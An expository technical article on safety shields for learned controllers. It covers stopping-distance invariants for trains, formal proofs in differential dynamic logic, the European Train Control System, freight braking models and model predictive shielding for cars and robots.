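# Safety shields that keep a learned agent able to stop in time

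## Learned agents, overrides and why the fallback is usually to stop

A safety shield is a component between a learned control program and the machine it controls. The shield checks every action the program proposes and changes any that would leave it unable to guarantee safety. Engineers also call it a safety filter or a run time assurance mechanism. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists applications in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms. Shields for machines on the ground usually rely on brakes, and allow any action that leaves the machine able to stop before it reaches the hazard.

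Suppose a learned program drives a train and earns more reward the sooner the train arrives. The train must halt before a fixed stopping point, which on a railway is the end of the movement authority, the stretch of line that the signalling system has cleared for the train. The train is running at 20 metres per second with 225 metres of track left, and full braking takes 1 metre per second off its speed every second, so it could still stop in 200 metres. The program proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for the next second. The train would then cover about 20 metres, reach 20.5 metres per second and need another 210 metres to stop. The total of 230 metres is five more than the train has, so the shield blocks the acceleration. The shield would allow the train to coast for that second, because coasting would use 20 metres and leave a braking distance of 200, for a total of 220.

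The program in this example is the *agent*. The *state* is the information that matters for what happens next, here the train's position and speed, and an *action* is a command from the agent, such as a level of traction or braking. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's behaviour by trial and error to make its total reward over time as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The result is a *policy*, a rule (often a neural network) for choosing an action from what the agent observes. A *control law*, such as "brake fully", also turns states into commands, but by a fixed formula that an engineer wrote.

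The agent, shield and train repeat the same loop every *control cycle*, a period of length T (one second in the example). Sensors measure the state, and the agent proposes an action. The shield calculates the position and speed the train would have after taking that action for the whole cycle, then checks whether full braking from there would stop it short of the stopping point. If so, the shield passes the action unaltered to the motors and brakes. If not, it sends a different command. In the simplest design, that command comes from the *backup controller*, a trusted control law that, for the train, applies full braking. Whichever command is sent stays in force until the cycle ends and the sensors measure again.

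The monitor checks the state that would follow an action because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. A monitor that checked only for present violations would classify this car as safe.

### Why penalties and good test results are not enough

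A reward that subtracts points whenever the train overruns, the obvious alternative, still makes a small enough risk worth taking to save time, however large the penalty. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each second of travel and 1,000 for an overrun. Braking a little later saves two seconds but, because the grip between wheel and rail varies, adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an overrun. On average, braking later gains 2 points and loses 1, so the best possible policy under this reward does it. Raising the penalty to 10,000 makes that risk not worth taking, but the agent would still accept a risk of one in ten thousand to save the same two seconds.

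That is the *best* policy, and training only approximates it. The agent also has to learn what penalty an overrun brings. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner must explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and that some of these will be harmful. Even after exploration, the action the agent rates best is not guaranteed to be safe. Training in a simulator makes the early overruns harmless, but the network could still behave unsafely in states the simulator never produced.

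A more careful version scores safety violations separately and requires their expected total to stay below a limit. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trading a strict guarantee for one about averages or probabilities. That kind of guarantee doesn't suit the train, because a policy can stay within the limit over ten thousand trips and still fail to stop in time on one of them. For plain reinforcement learning without a model of the machine, the paper's overview of methods lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic".

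Testing alone is not a practical way to rule out rare failures in a trained policy. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation sets its limit at events with a probability of 10⁻⁹, about one in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a policy's failure rate is below that limit would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. The test conditions would have to match those of real service, and the count would have to restart whenever the network was retrained.

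Some researchers try to prove the network itself safe, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of such controllers and the way they keep changing often put a rigorous guarantee out of reach. With a shield, engineers need to verify only the fallback and the check that triggers it, which are much simpler than the network. "Brake fully" produces a motion that a student can solve on paper, and the check compares two distances. Neither depends on what the agent is trying to achieve or how it decides, so the verification gets no harder as the agent grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change the agent. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a shield does not replace all confidence in the controller behind it. If the agent triggers its shield every few seconds, the train is safe but hardly usable.

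### Why the backup controller stops the machine

A guarantee has to cover all later time, but a shield can look only a limited time ahead. Stopping solves this problem because a train at rest with its brakes on stays where it is. In the example, full braking brings the train to rest after 20 seconds, so if nothing goes wrong during those 20 seconds, nothing will go wrong afterwards, and the shield doesn't need to look further ahead. A condition that stays true once it is true is called *invariant*. Hobbs and colleagues note that states of rest are invariant, which is why ground vehicles, and aircraft that can land vertically, commonly use a stopping manoeuvre as their backup.

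Some machines need a backup other than stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft falls if it stops moving forward, so its backup may be a circle it can safely repeat, and a spacecraft's may be a safe orbit. Some backups only get the machine out of immediate danger. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, for example, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The agent in this case was human, and the system worked without any model of why he had stopped flying.

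Stopping is not automatically safe on the ground either. It helps only if the machine can safely stay where it stops, which is true of a train on a track closed to other traffic but doubtful for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. A stopped machine can also start moving again, as a train on a gradient does if its brakes release.

### From train stops to shielded learning

The principle predates computers. *The New York Subway*, a book that the Interborough Rapid Transit Company issued in 1904, describes a train stop at every block signal. The train stop applies the air brakes if a train passes the signal at danger. In the common mechanical form, an arm rises beside the rail and strikes a valve on the train. A spring holds the arm up and lowering it takes power, so a power failure also stops trains.

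Such a device works only if there is enough track beyond it for the train to stop. The company ran braking tests, drew curves of stopping distance against speed with corrections for gradients of up to 2 per cent, and plotted the highest speed a train could reach at each point of the line. It then added 50 per cent to the braking distance for adverse conditions. At 35 miles per hour the measured braking distance was 465 feet, so the protected length behind a standing train became at least 697 feet. As with today's shields, the calculation does not rely on the driver's good sense, and the device acts only when someone has disregarded the signal. A fixed arm has to allow for the fastest train that could arrive at that spot, but a shield on board can measure the train's actual speed and so interfere less.

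In robotics, the same rule became part of how a program chooses a command. Fox, Burgard and Thrun derived their method from the motion dynamics of a wheeled robot in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1997). Their conference version, *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1996), describes the steps. The program first considers only the "dynamic window", the forward and turning speeds that the robot can reach within a short interval. It discards every pair of speeds from which the robot could not stop safely along the resulting path. It then picks the remaining pair that scores best on progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle. Their robot RHINO drove this way among people at up to 95 centimetres per second. One program still did both the planning and the checking, so there was no untrusted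 planner to constrain.

That separation came from software engineering. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents a way for factories and defence systems to replace control software while it is running, even when the new version has errors. The usual protection, running several copies of a program that vote on the output, does not help. If an engineer upgrades a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If the engineer upgrades the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. The paper's Simplex architecture allows redundant controllers to behave differently as long as each meets the same safety requirements.

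Sha restated the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting routine but not a fast one. They let the fast routine rearrange the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow routine sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does.

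Control is harder than sorting in that there is often no way to tell whether a steering or throttle command is correct. Sha argues that it doesn't have to be. The monitor checks only whether the state after the command would still lie in the region that the simple controller can handle. It rejects any command that might lead outside that region and accepts the rest. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older control laws of the 747. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, applied Simplex to a laboratory testbed of cars that had been colliding because the camera system mislocated them. Her version reported positions correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and gave each a confidence level, so that a car stopped when its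 position was in doubt.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to learning agents, building on earlier work by Bloem and others on shields for conventional systems. They required the agent to satisfy the safety specification both during and after training, and the shield to forbid an action only if it could endanger safety. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or correct an unsafe choice afterwards.

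They compute the shield in advance by treating safety as a game against the environment. The procedure Koenighofer and colleagues describe marks the unsafe states first and works backwards. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until no more states qualify. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. For the train, the marked states are the combinations of position and speed at which even full braking comes too late.

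### The form of the guarantee

None of these constructions depends on how the agent works. All of them depend on a model of the world. The environment model of Alshiekh and colleagues may be coarse, but it has to be conservative, which means that it must allow for everything the real environment can do. Hobbs and colleagues state the consequence bluntly: where a real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. Sha adds demands on the computer itself, since faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must run on time. For the learned train driver, the assumptions come to this:

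- At the outset the train can stop within the track it has left.
- Full braking always slows the train at least as strongly as the calculation supposes.
- The stopping point is where the shield has it and does not move towards the train, and the errors in measured position and speed stay within the allowance made for them.
- The shield finishes its check, and its command takes effect, within the time allowed.
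- The shield's software carries out the rule that engineers proved, and neither the agent nor an attacker can alter it or bypass it.
- The train can safely remain where it comes to rest.

If these assumptions hold, no action by the agent can take the train past the stopping point, even if the agent is a network at the start of training that issues random commands.

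## The stopping-distance margin and the proof that it is preserved

The calculation behind the train's shield uses the train's position x, its speed v, the stopping point e and the deceleration B under full braking. Full braking brings the train to rest in v/B seconds. Its speed falls evenly over that time, so it averages v/2 and the train covers v²/(2B) metres, the *braking distance*. In the earlier example, a speed of 20 m/s and a deceleration of 1 m/s² give a braking distance of 200 metres. The *stopping-distance margin* is the remaining track minus the braking distance, or e − x − v²/(2B). Once the margin is negative, no command can keep the train from passing the stopping point.

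A shield that checks only that the present margin is not negative can let the train overrun its stopping point. With 225 metres left, the same train has a margin of 25 metres, so this shield would let it accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for the next second. It would then have 204.75 metres left and need about 210.1 to stop. Even with full braking from then on, the train would pass the stopping point at about 3.3 m/s and come to rest 5.4 metres beyond it. If it had started with exactly 200 metres left, it would have overrun by about 30 metres.

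The shield therefore has to work out the margin at the end of the coming cycle. Accelerating at A for T seconds takes the train vT + AT²/2 metres further and raises its speed to v + AT, so the shield permits this only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

In the example, the train may accelerate only with about 230.4 metres left. Putting any other acceleration a in place of A gives the track that each action needs:

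| Action for one second | Distance in the cycle (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Braking distance from there (m) | Track needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 0.5 m/s² | 20.25 | 20.5 | 210.1 | 230.4 |
| Coast | 20 | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Brake at 0.5 m/s² | 19.75 | 19.5 | 190.1 | 209.9 |
| Brake fully at 1 m/s² | 19.5 | 19 | 180.5 | 200 |

Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, write the requirement as v²/2B + (1 + A/B)(vT + AT²/2), which explains these totals. The first term is the braking distance at the present speed. The second is the distance covered during the cycle, multiplied by 1 + A/B because each metre travelled under acceleration uses up a metre of track and adds A/B metres to the later braking distance. In the example, accelerating for a metre reduces the margin by 1.5 metres, and coasting for a metre reduces it by one. Full braking leaves the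 margin unchanged, since the braking distance shrinks as fast as the remaining track.

The length of the control cycle, T, has a large effect on the distance required. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) put a train controller's reaction time at about one second, but add that controllers often keep a decision in force for ten. The example train would need 537.5 metres ahead of it before it could accelerate with T = 10, but only 203 metres with T = 0.1.

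Neither a fixed gap nor a time headway matches this margin at every speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A fixed gap of 200 metres is exactly what the train needs at 20 metres per second, but four times what it needs at 10 and less than half of what it needs at 30. A time headway, like the two-second rule that drivers learn, gives a gap that grows only in proportion to speed. Ten seconds of headway gives the right 200 metres at 20 metres per second but only 300 at 30, where the train needs 450. Headways make more sense behind a moving vehicle, which also needs room to stop.

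### Three things to prove

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small version of the train problem. In each cycle the train either brakes at B, which needs no check, or accelerates at A, which requires the inequality above to hold. It then moves for at most T seconds before the next decision, and braking never makes it roll backwards. The theorem is that a train starting with x + v²/2B ≤ e never passes e, however long it runs and whichever permitted action it takes in each cycle. The proof uses the starting condition, which means that the margin is not negative, as its invariant.

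The invariant must imply safety. It does because v²/2B is never negative, so if x + v²/2B is at most e, then x is too.

Each permitted action has to preserve the invariant. If full braking began now, the train would come to rest at q = x + v²/(2B). At acceleration a, the position grows at v metres per second and the braking distance at va/B, so q moves forward at a rate of v(1 + a/B). Under full braking, a is −B and the rate is zero, so q stays at or before e. Under acceleration, q moves forward throughout the cycle, and the inequality already ensures that its final value is at or before e. Every earlier value of q is further back, so the invariant also holds if the cycle ends early.

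Finally, the shield must permit at least one action in every state that satisfies the invariant, or the train could be left without a command. This condition holds because full braking is always available.

The theorem follows by induction. The invariant holds at the start, each cycle preserves it, and while it holds the train has not passed e.

A shield's check can fail to preserve the stopping-distance margin at low speed. The check printed in a second version of the model by Feng and colleagues, where the agent may choose any acceleration between −B and A, has this gap. Suppose a train is moving at 0.2 metres per second with two centimetres of track left, just enough to stop under full braking, and the agent proposes braking at only 0.5 m/s² for one second. The train would need four centimetres to stop. But the formula treats the train as rolling backwards once it has stopped, which gives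 a total distance slightly below zero, so the shield allows the action. A shield can close this gap by requiring v + aT ≥ 0 for every action except full braking. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, includes that condition in a model of a self-driving car's controller.

The invariant also covers as many states as any invariant could. In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) call braking forever the dominant strategy, meaning that if it does not keep the train safe, no other strategy will. Their program automatically derives the train's invariant and acceleration check from a sketch that gives only the possible actions, the physics and the safety requirement.

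### A proof that a computer can check

For the small train model a page of algebra is enough. Realistic models need many more steps, and a slip in one of them could cost lives, so researchers write the theorem in a formal language and have a program check the proof. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes such a language, *differential dynamic logic*. It combines ordinary program steps with differential equations, which describe continuous motion. The train theorem has the form

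Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Init is the starting condition, Ctrl is the choice of an action, Plant is the motion that follows, and Safe is the requirement x ≤ e. The star repeats choice and motion any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if Init is true now, Safe will be true after any number of cycles. Safe will also be true at every moment within a cycle, because a run may end at any time while the train is moving.

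Ctrl is (a := −B) ∪ (?room; a := A), where "room" abbreviates the inequality for acceleration. The symbol ∪ means that either side may run, and the question mark discards any run in which the condition after it is false. The choice between the sides represents the agent's decision, and one proof covers every way of making it. The *control envelope* is the set of actions that the tests allow. For the train, it always contains full braking, and it contains acceleration whenever "room" is true.

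Because runs that fail a test are discarded, a controller would have no runs left if every branch began with a test and all the tests failed. Any statement about every run would then be true because no run could violate it, so a stuck controller would count as safe. The third obligation rules this out by requiring at least one run whenever the invariant holds. It is written Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true, where Inv is the invariant and the angle brackets mean "after at least one run".

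The program KeYmaera X checks such proofs by applying the axioms of the logic one at a time. Platzer reports that fewer than 2,000 lines of its code have to be correct for its results to be trustworthy. Researchers have also checked the soundness of the logic in two other provers, Isabelle and Coq. The weaker point is the arithmetic at the end of a proof, which KeYmaera X normally passes to outside software such as Mathematica. Algorithms can settle any question about polynomials over the real numbers, but their running time can grow extremely fast. They can easily handle the small train model, but *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that they do not scale to large verification problems.

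### The European Train Control System

Platzer and Quesel used an earlier version of the prover on the cooperation protocol of the European Train Control System, a signalling standard. At the standard's highest level, trackside computers extend each train's movement authority by radio as the line ahead clears. The researchers' first model followed the protocol's informal specification and was unsafe. The specification mentions a point at which the train must start braking but omits the conditions for choosing that point safely.

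They found the missing conditions by working backwards from the physics. A train under full braking respects its authority if and only if v² − d² ≤ 2B(e − x), where d is the speed at which it may pass e. With d = 0 this is the earlier invariant. Slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second takes 150 metres, compared with 200 for a full stop. The train must also start braking early enough that the inequality would still hold after one more cycle of acceleration. Both conditions are exact, and the paper shows that any configuration that violates them has a counterexample.

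The trackside computer is also restricted to issuing authorities that are safe for any train that could obey the previous one, because radio messages arrive late or not at all and it has only a rough estimate of the train's position and speed. If both authorities require a full stop, the stopping point may move forwards but never back. In an emergency, the computer instead orders the train to brake at once.

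Platzer and Quesel also show that if every train stays within its authority and the authorities never overlap, no two trains collide. To prove a whole railway safe, it is therefore enough to prove the rule for one train and check that the trackside computer never assigns overlapping authorities.

### From the proof to a runtime check

A proved controller is close to being a shield. Feng and colleagues show that if the controller part of the model contains no loops or differential equations, one can extract a program that checks whether a proposed action is allowed in a given state. For the train, this program evaluates the inequality, which already contains the solution of the equations of motion, so the program doesn't need to simulate any motion. The proof that an allowed action always exists also yields the fallback, which here is full braking. The tool ModelPlex derives these checking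 programs from KeYmaera X models.

The guarantee holds only as far as the model fits the machine, so ModelPlex produces a second check that compares the machine's measured motion with the model's equations. A train braking at exactly 1 m/s² from 20 m/s should be moving at 19 m/s one second later and have covered 19.5 metres. If the measurements differ, the proof no longer applies to this train, whatever the agent proposes. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fulton and Platzer used both checks when they first applied this method to reinforcement learning in 2018.

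Ishii used the second kind of check on Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars. He proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified controller brings a car close to a target point at an acceptable speed, then examined recordings of simulated drives for moments when the real software went outside the model's limits. One condition in the model resembles the train's inequality. It requires that the distance the car covers in the next cycle, plus the distance it then needs to get up to its minimum speed, not exceed the distance left. The software reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. Because Ishii ran the check on recordings, it measured how well the software fits the model and did not override anything.

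### Slopes, air brakes and drag

The formula v²/2B assumes level track, brakes that act at once and no air resistance. The European Union Agency for Railways describes the calculation used on European trains as a complex set of equations. The US Federal Railroad Administration has a model of freight-train motion that adds up the forces from slope, curves, brakes, locomotive and resistance. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer were the first to prove controllers safe for this model with all its forces. They left quantities such as braking strength and maximum slope as symbols, so a railway can insert its own values without redoing the proof.

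Their first controller assumes that the train is always on the steepest descent the line allows. If gravity there adds m to the acceleration, the brakes achieve only B − m and the braking distance becomes v²/2(B − m). On a descent of 2 per cent, m is about 0.196 m/s², and the example train needs about 249 metres to stop instead of 200. A shield that assumed level track would let it run on until 200 metres remained, and it would overrun by 49. The slope also helps the train to speed up during the cycle, so the full check becomes

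x + vT + (A + m)T²/2 + (v + (A + m)T)²/2(B − m) ≤ e,

which requires about 287 metres instead of 230. This controller ignores curves, drag and air brakes altogether. The proof holds anyway, because all three can only shorten the stopping distance.

Most of a line is not at its steepest, so the second controller is less pessimistic. It looks up the slope under the train and adds the most that the slope can change within one cycle. Calculating that change is circular, because it depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. The researchers therefore start by assuming the steepest descent, which gives a crude upper bound on speed. They use this to bound the change in slope, then calculate a tighter bound on speed from the result. Repeating the procedure would tighten the bound further, but each repetition would help less and make the proof longer.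 For the braking that follows the cycle, this controller still assumes the steepest descent.

Air brakes build up gradually because the change in air pressure has to travel along the train. If the example train's braking rose evenly to 1 m/s² over ten seconds, the train would cover about 183 metres in that time and slow to 15 metres per second. It would then need another 112.5 metres to stop, for a total of about 296. Mitsch, Gario and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*, had already proved that a controller that accounts for this build-up is safe on level track. They also proved the safety of a simpler controller, which assumes that the brakes do nothing until they reach full strength. With that controller, the example train would have to allow 400 metres.

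When brakes take time to build up pressure, a train's position and speed no longer determine whether it can stop in time. Two trains at the same place and speed may need different distances to stop because one has already built up more brake pressure, so the invariant has to include the state of the brakes. Kabra and colleagues split the proof for braking into three cases: the brakes are already at full strength, they will reach full strength before the train stops, or the train will stop before they do.

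With drag, the exact solution for the train's speed involves the tangent function, because the standard formula for train resistance has one term that grows with speed and another that grows with its square. No algorithm can settle every question about formulas with such functions, but algorithms can do so for polynomials. The researchers therefore replace the exact stopping distance with a polynomial that is never smaller than it.

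The simplest replacement sets drag to zero. A more accurate one holds drag constant at its value from the start of the cycle. If the train can still accelerate against that drag, the real drag grows as the train speeds up, so the train is never faster than estimated. If drag is already slowing the train, the real drag weakens as the speed drops, so the estimated speed could be too low. The controller checks for this second case and, when it applies, uses the formula without drag.

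### How much track the proved controller saves

A controller that brakes too early is safe but wastes track and time. *Undershoot* is railway engineers' term for the distance by which a train stops short of its target. Mitsch and colleagues report that the Federal Railroad Administration wants at least 99.9995 per cent of enforced stops to end before the target, with an undershoot of at most 500 feet at speeds below 30 miles per hour and 1,000 feet at speeds above that. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) evaluates braking algorithms by simulating many trains and estimating the probability of each outcome.

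Kabra and colleagues compared their controller with an existing algorithm from research for the same agency. That algorithm predicts the stopping distance by simulating the train's motion in small time steps, then adds a safety offset. In the main test, a loaded freight train of 75 cars entered a shallow valley at 60 miles per hour and had to stop within 7,910 feet. The track ran from 0.5 per cent downhill to 0.5 per cent uphill. The existing algorithm braked at 3,609 feet and stopped the train 2,021 feet short of the limit, twice the permitted undershoot. The proved controller braked at 5,368 feet and stopped the train 332 feet short.

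The existing algorithm needed the offset, though. When the researchers removed it, the algorithm overshot by 9 feet, and it underestimated the stopping distance for 19 of the roughly 400 stopping points they tried in this valley. Stepwise simulation can make the predicted distance too long or too short, and changing the step size only shifts these errors. A proved upper bound doesn't have them, so it needs no offset.

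The comparison still favors the proved controller, because the simulated train behaved exactly as the controller's parameters implied. Brosseau and Ede (2009), in *Development of an Adaptive Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm*, explain that railways add offsets because many of the quantities that affect stopping distance are uncertain. A railway that knew its trains' braking force less precisely would have to enter a pessimistic value for the theorem to apply, and would lose some of the saved track. The allowance needed for real brakes has to be found by measurement, since the proof does not determine it.

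### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only when its starting condition is true. Kabra and colleagues simulated a case where it is false, with a train of 128 cars standing on a 3 per cent descent, too heavy for its locomotives to hold. When released, the train rolls past its required stopping point before the air brakes build up enough force to stop it. Its speed is zero before release, so it would pass a check based on v²/2B. The proof's assumptions exclude this train because they require locomotives strong enough to hold it still on the steepest slope.

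The researchers also simulated underpowered locomotives on a hill with 3 per cent slopes. Their controller stopped the train 528 feet short, while the existing algorithm stopped it 1,539 feet short. This is encouraging, but only simulation supports it, because the theorem doesn't cover such trains. A shield therefore needs to check both the margin and the other assumptions when it takes over. If the train is already past the point where it can stop in time, full braking is still the best command, but it can only reduce the speed at which the train overruns.

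The theorem also holds for a train that never moves, and for one whose shield rejects every acceleration, since full braking remains available and the train never passes e. The safety proof would therefore not reveal a mistake that made the check far too strict. Platzer and Quesel separately proved that for every position on the line, some run of the system takes the train there, provided that the trackside computer can keep extending the train's authority, so the safety conditions do not lock the train in place. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a method that constructs control envelopes for safety and progress together. Even these envelopes may let an agent repeat a step any number of times, as long as some way of finishing remains open.

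## Backup controllers and the states they can recover from

A train cannot steer, so if full braking will not stop it in time, nothing else will. Most machines have more ways to avoid an accident. A car can swerve, a drone can climb, and a walking robot can take an extra step to regain its balance. On these machines, the actions a shield can permit depend on the backup controller the engineers chose, and a poor choice makes the machine slower without making it any safer.

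Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary van in its lane. With full braking at 7.5 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop. It could also swerve. If it has to move 2.5 metres sideways to clear the van, and its tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the swerve takes one second and 30 metres of road. The car then needs another second to straighten up and drifts a further 2.5 metres sideways, so the road beside the van has to be wide and clear.

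Once the car has stopped behind the van with its brakes on, it is in a *lasting safe state*, meaning that it is safe and the backup controller can keep it safe. When the car is 80 metres from the van and still at full speed, it is in a *recoverable state*, because braking would bring it to a lasting safe state without passing through an unsafe one. At 10 metres it is doomed, because it will reach the van in a third of a second, and in that time it can move less than 30 centimetres sideways or lose 2.5 metres per second of speed.

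In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows afterwards (Fraichard and Asama, *Inevitable collision states*). The robot need not be near an obstacle yet. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no manoeuvre can get it through, every state inside the cave is an inevitable collision state, and so is every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid the entrance. A car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley is not in such a state, because it can stop there and stay stopped.

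### The largest safe set and the set one backup can certify

At 45 metres from the van, the car can still avoid a collision by swerving, but a shield whose backup only brakes cannot certify this state, because full braking would end in a collision. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the machine safe for ever the *viability kernel*. The states from which a given backup can recover are a subset of this kernel, often a much smaller one, though for the train the two sets are the same.

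For the car, the gap widens with speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed. At 15 metres per second, each manoeuvre takes 15 metres. At 40 metres per second, braking takes about 107 metres and swerving takes 40. A shield whose only backup is braking would make the car slow down from 60 metres away, even if the agent was about to change lanes safely 50 metres away. With the van 45 metres ahead, the shield would limit the car to 26 metres per second. At low speed, braking needs less room than swerving, and swerving may not help at all against a wall.

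Knowing the viability kernel would remove this drawback, but engineers can compute the kernel only for simple machines. The usual numerical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, divides the states into a grid and computes the result of the best possible control from every cell. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has a million cells for a machine with three state variables and 10²⁰ for one with ten. LaValle notes that sampling-based planning programs do not compute the doomed region, because it is too complicated.

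A shield can check only the state the machine is about to enter, instead of computing every state the backup controller can recover from. It does this by simulating the backup controller once from that state, which is usually quick.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turns this idea into an algorithm. In each control cycle the shield does the following:

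1. It simulates the agent's proposed action for one cycle.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller for up to N cycles.
3. If the simulation reaches a lasting safe state without first passing through an unsafe one, the shield sends the agent's action to the machine.
4. If the simulation meets an unsafe state, or the N cycles run out, the shield sends the backup controller's action for the present state.

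The agent regains control in the next cycle when its proposal passes the check, so a robot that has begun to slow down does not have to stop completely. The stopping-distance check for the train follows the same steps, except that it uses a formula instead of simulating the backup controller.

A machine that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, none of which is unsafe. The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state. If the shield accepts the agent's action, the next state is recoverable, because the shield has just checked this by simulation. If the shield rejects the action, the backup controller acts for one cycle. From a recoverable state, the backup controller would reach a lasting safe state in some number of cycles, k. If k is zero, the machine is already in a lasting safe state and the backup controller keeps it there. Otherwise, the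 next state is k − 1 cycles from a lasting safe state, so it is recoverable too. The proof assumes that the simulation predicts the machine's motion exactly and that the shield has the correct obstacle positions.

The computing time per cycle grows only in proportion to N, and a simulation that takes too long can count as a failure. The method also works in new surroundings, because the simulation can use the obstacles that the robot's sensors have just detected. A shield that engineers verify entirely in advance has to cover every arrangement of obstacles with extra state variables.

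Bastani tested the algorithm on the cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The agent was a neural network trained to move the cart steadily to the right, and the safety requirement was that the pole stay within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the agent met the requirement without a shield, and adding one only reduced the distance travelled. When the same agent ran for 1,000 steps without the shield, it still travelled far, but the pole was beyond the limit almost all the time. With the shield, the pole stayed within the limit throughout all 100 random runs.

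The proof that the backup controller can hold the pole upright requires polynomial equations of motion, but the cart-pole's are not polynomial. Bastani used a close polynomial approximation in this experiment and acknowledges that the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

Model predictive shielding did less well in a later comparison. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) used it as a baseline in a task where a simulated vehicle had to stay in its lane. Of 10,000 episodes, 97.8 per cent were safe, and in the worst case the vehicle went 0.67 metres beyond the limit. In a second task, with a drone, every episode was safe. The theorem rules out violations when its assumptions hold, so the lane-keeping set-up must have broken one of them. Yun and colleagues note that the violations occurred under sampled control, where the controller acts only at intervals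 while the vehicle moves continuously. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that checking a simulated path at separate instants does not prove that the path stays safe between them. Engineers can use smaller time steps or add a margin to cover the gaps.

### How far ahead the simulation must run

The simulation has to be long enough for the backup to finish. For braking, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* that the horizon must exceed the stopping time under maximum braking. If the example train has just accelerated to 20.5 metres per second, a shield with one-second cycles has to simulate 21 cycles of braking.

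A shorter horizon causes different problems depending on what the shield requires at the end of it. Suppose the shield simulates 10 seconds of full braking and checks only that the train does not overrun in that time. With 160 metres of track left, the train covers 150 metres during the simulation and is still moving at 10 metres per second. The check passes, but the train will overrun by 40 metres. Bastani's algorithm avoids this error because it requires the simulation to reach a lasting safe state. With the same 10-second horizon, it would keep the train safe but limit it to 10 metres per second, half its speed. It would reject every action that left the train moving faster, because the train would then need more than 10 seconds to stop.

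Hobbs and colleagues point out that a very long horizon also makes the prediction less accurate, because small errors in the model or the measurements can grow along the simulated path. Engineers can shorten the path by proving in advance that the system can stay safe indefinitely from a larger region of states. Fraichard (2007) adds in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* that a horizon equal to the stopping time is enough only if nothing else is moving, since otherwise a collision may happen after the robot has stopped.

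### From full braking to trained networks

Full braking is the easiest backup to prove safe, although engineers still have to measure how strong the real brakes are. A machine that has to balance needs a two-part backup. A *recovery law* brings it close to a point of balance, and a *holding law* then keeps it there. For a running robot, Bastani suggests a recovery law that slows the robot until it is standing still and a holding law that keeps it upright. Only the holding law needs a proof in advance. For this law, he uses a linear quadratic regulator, which sets the motor command in proportion to how far each variable is from its target.

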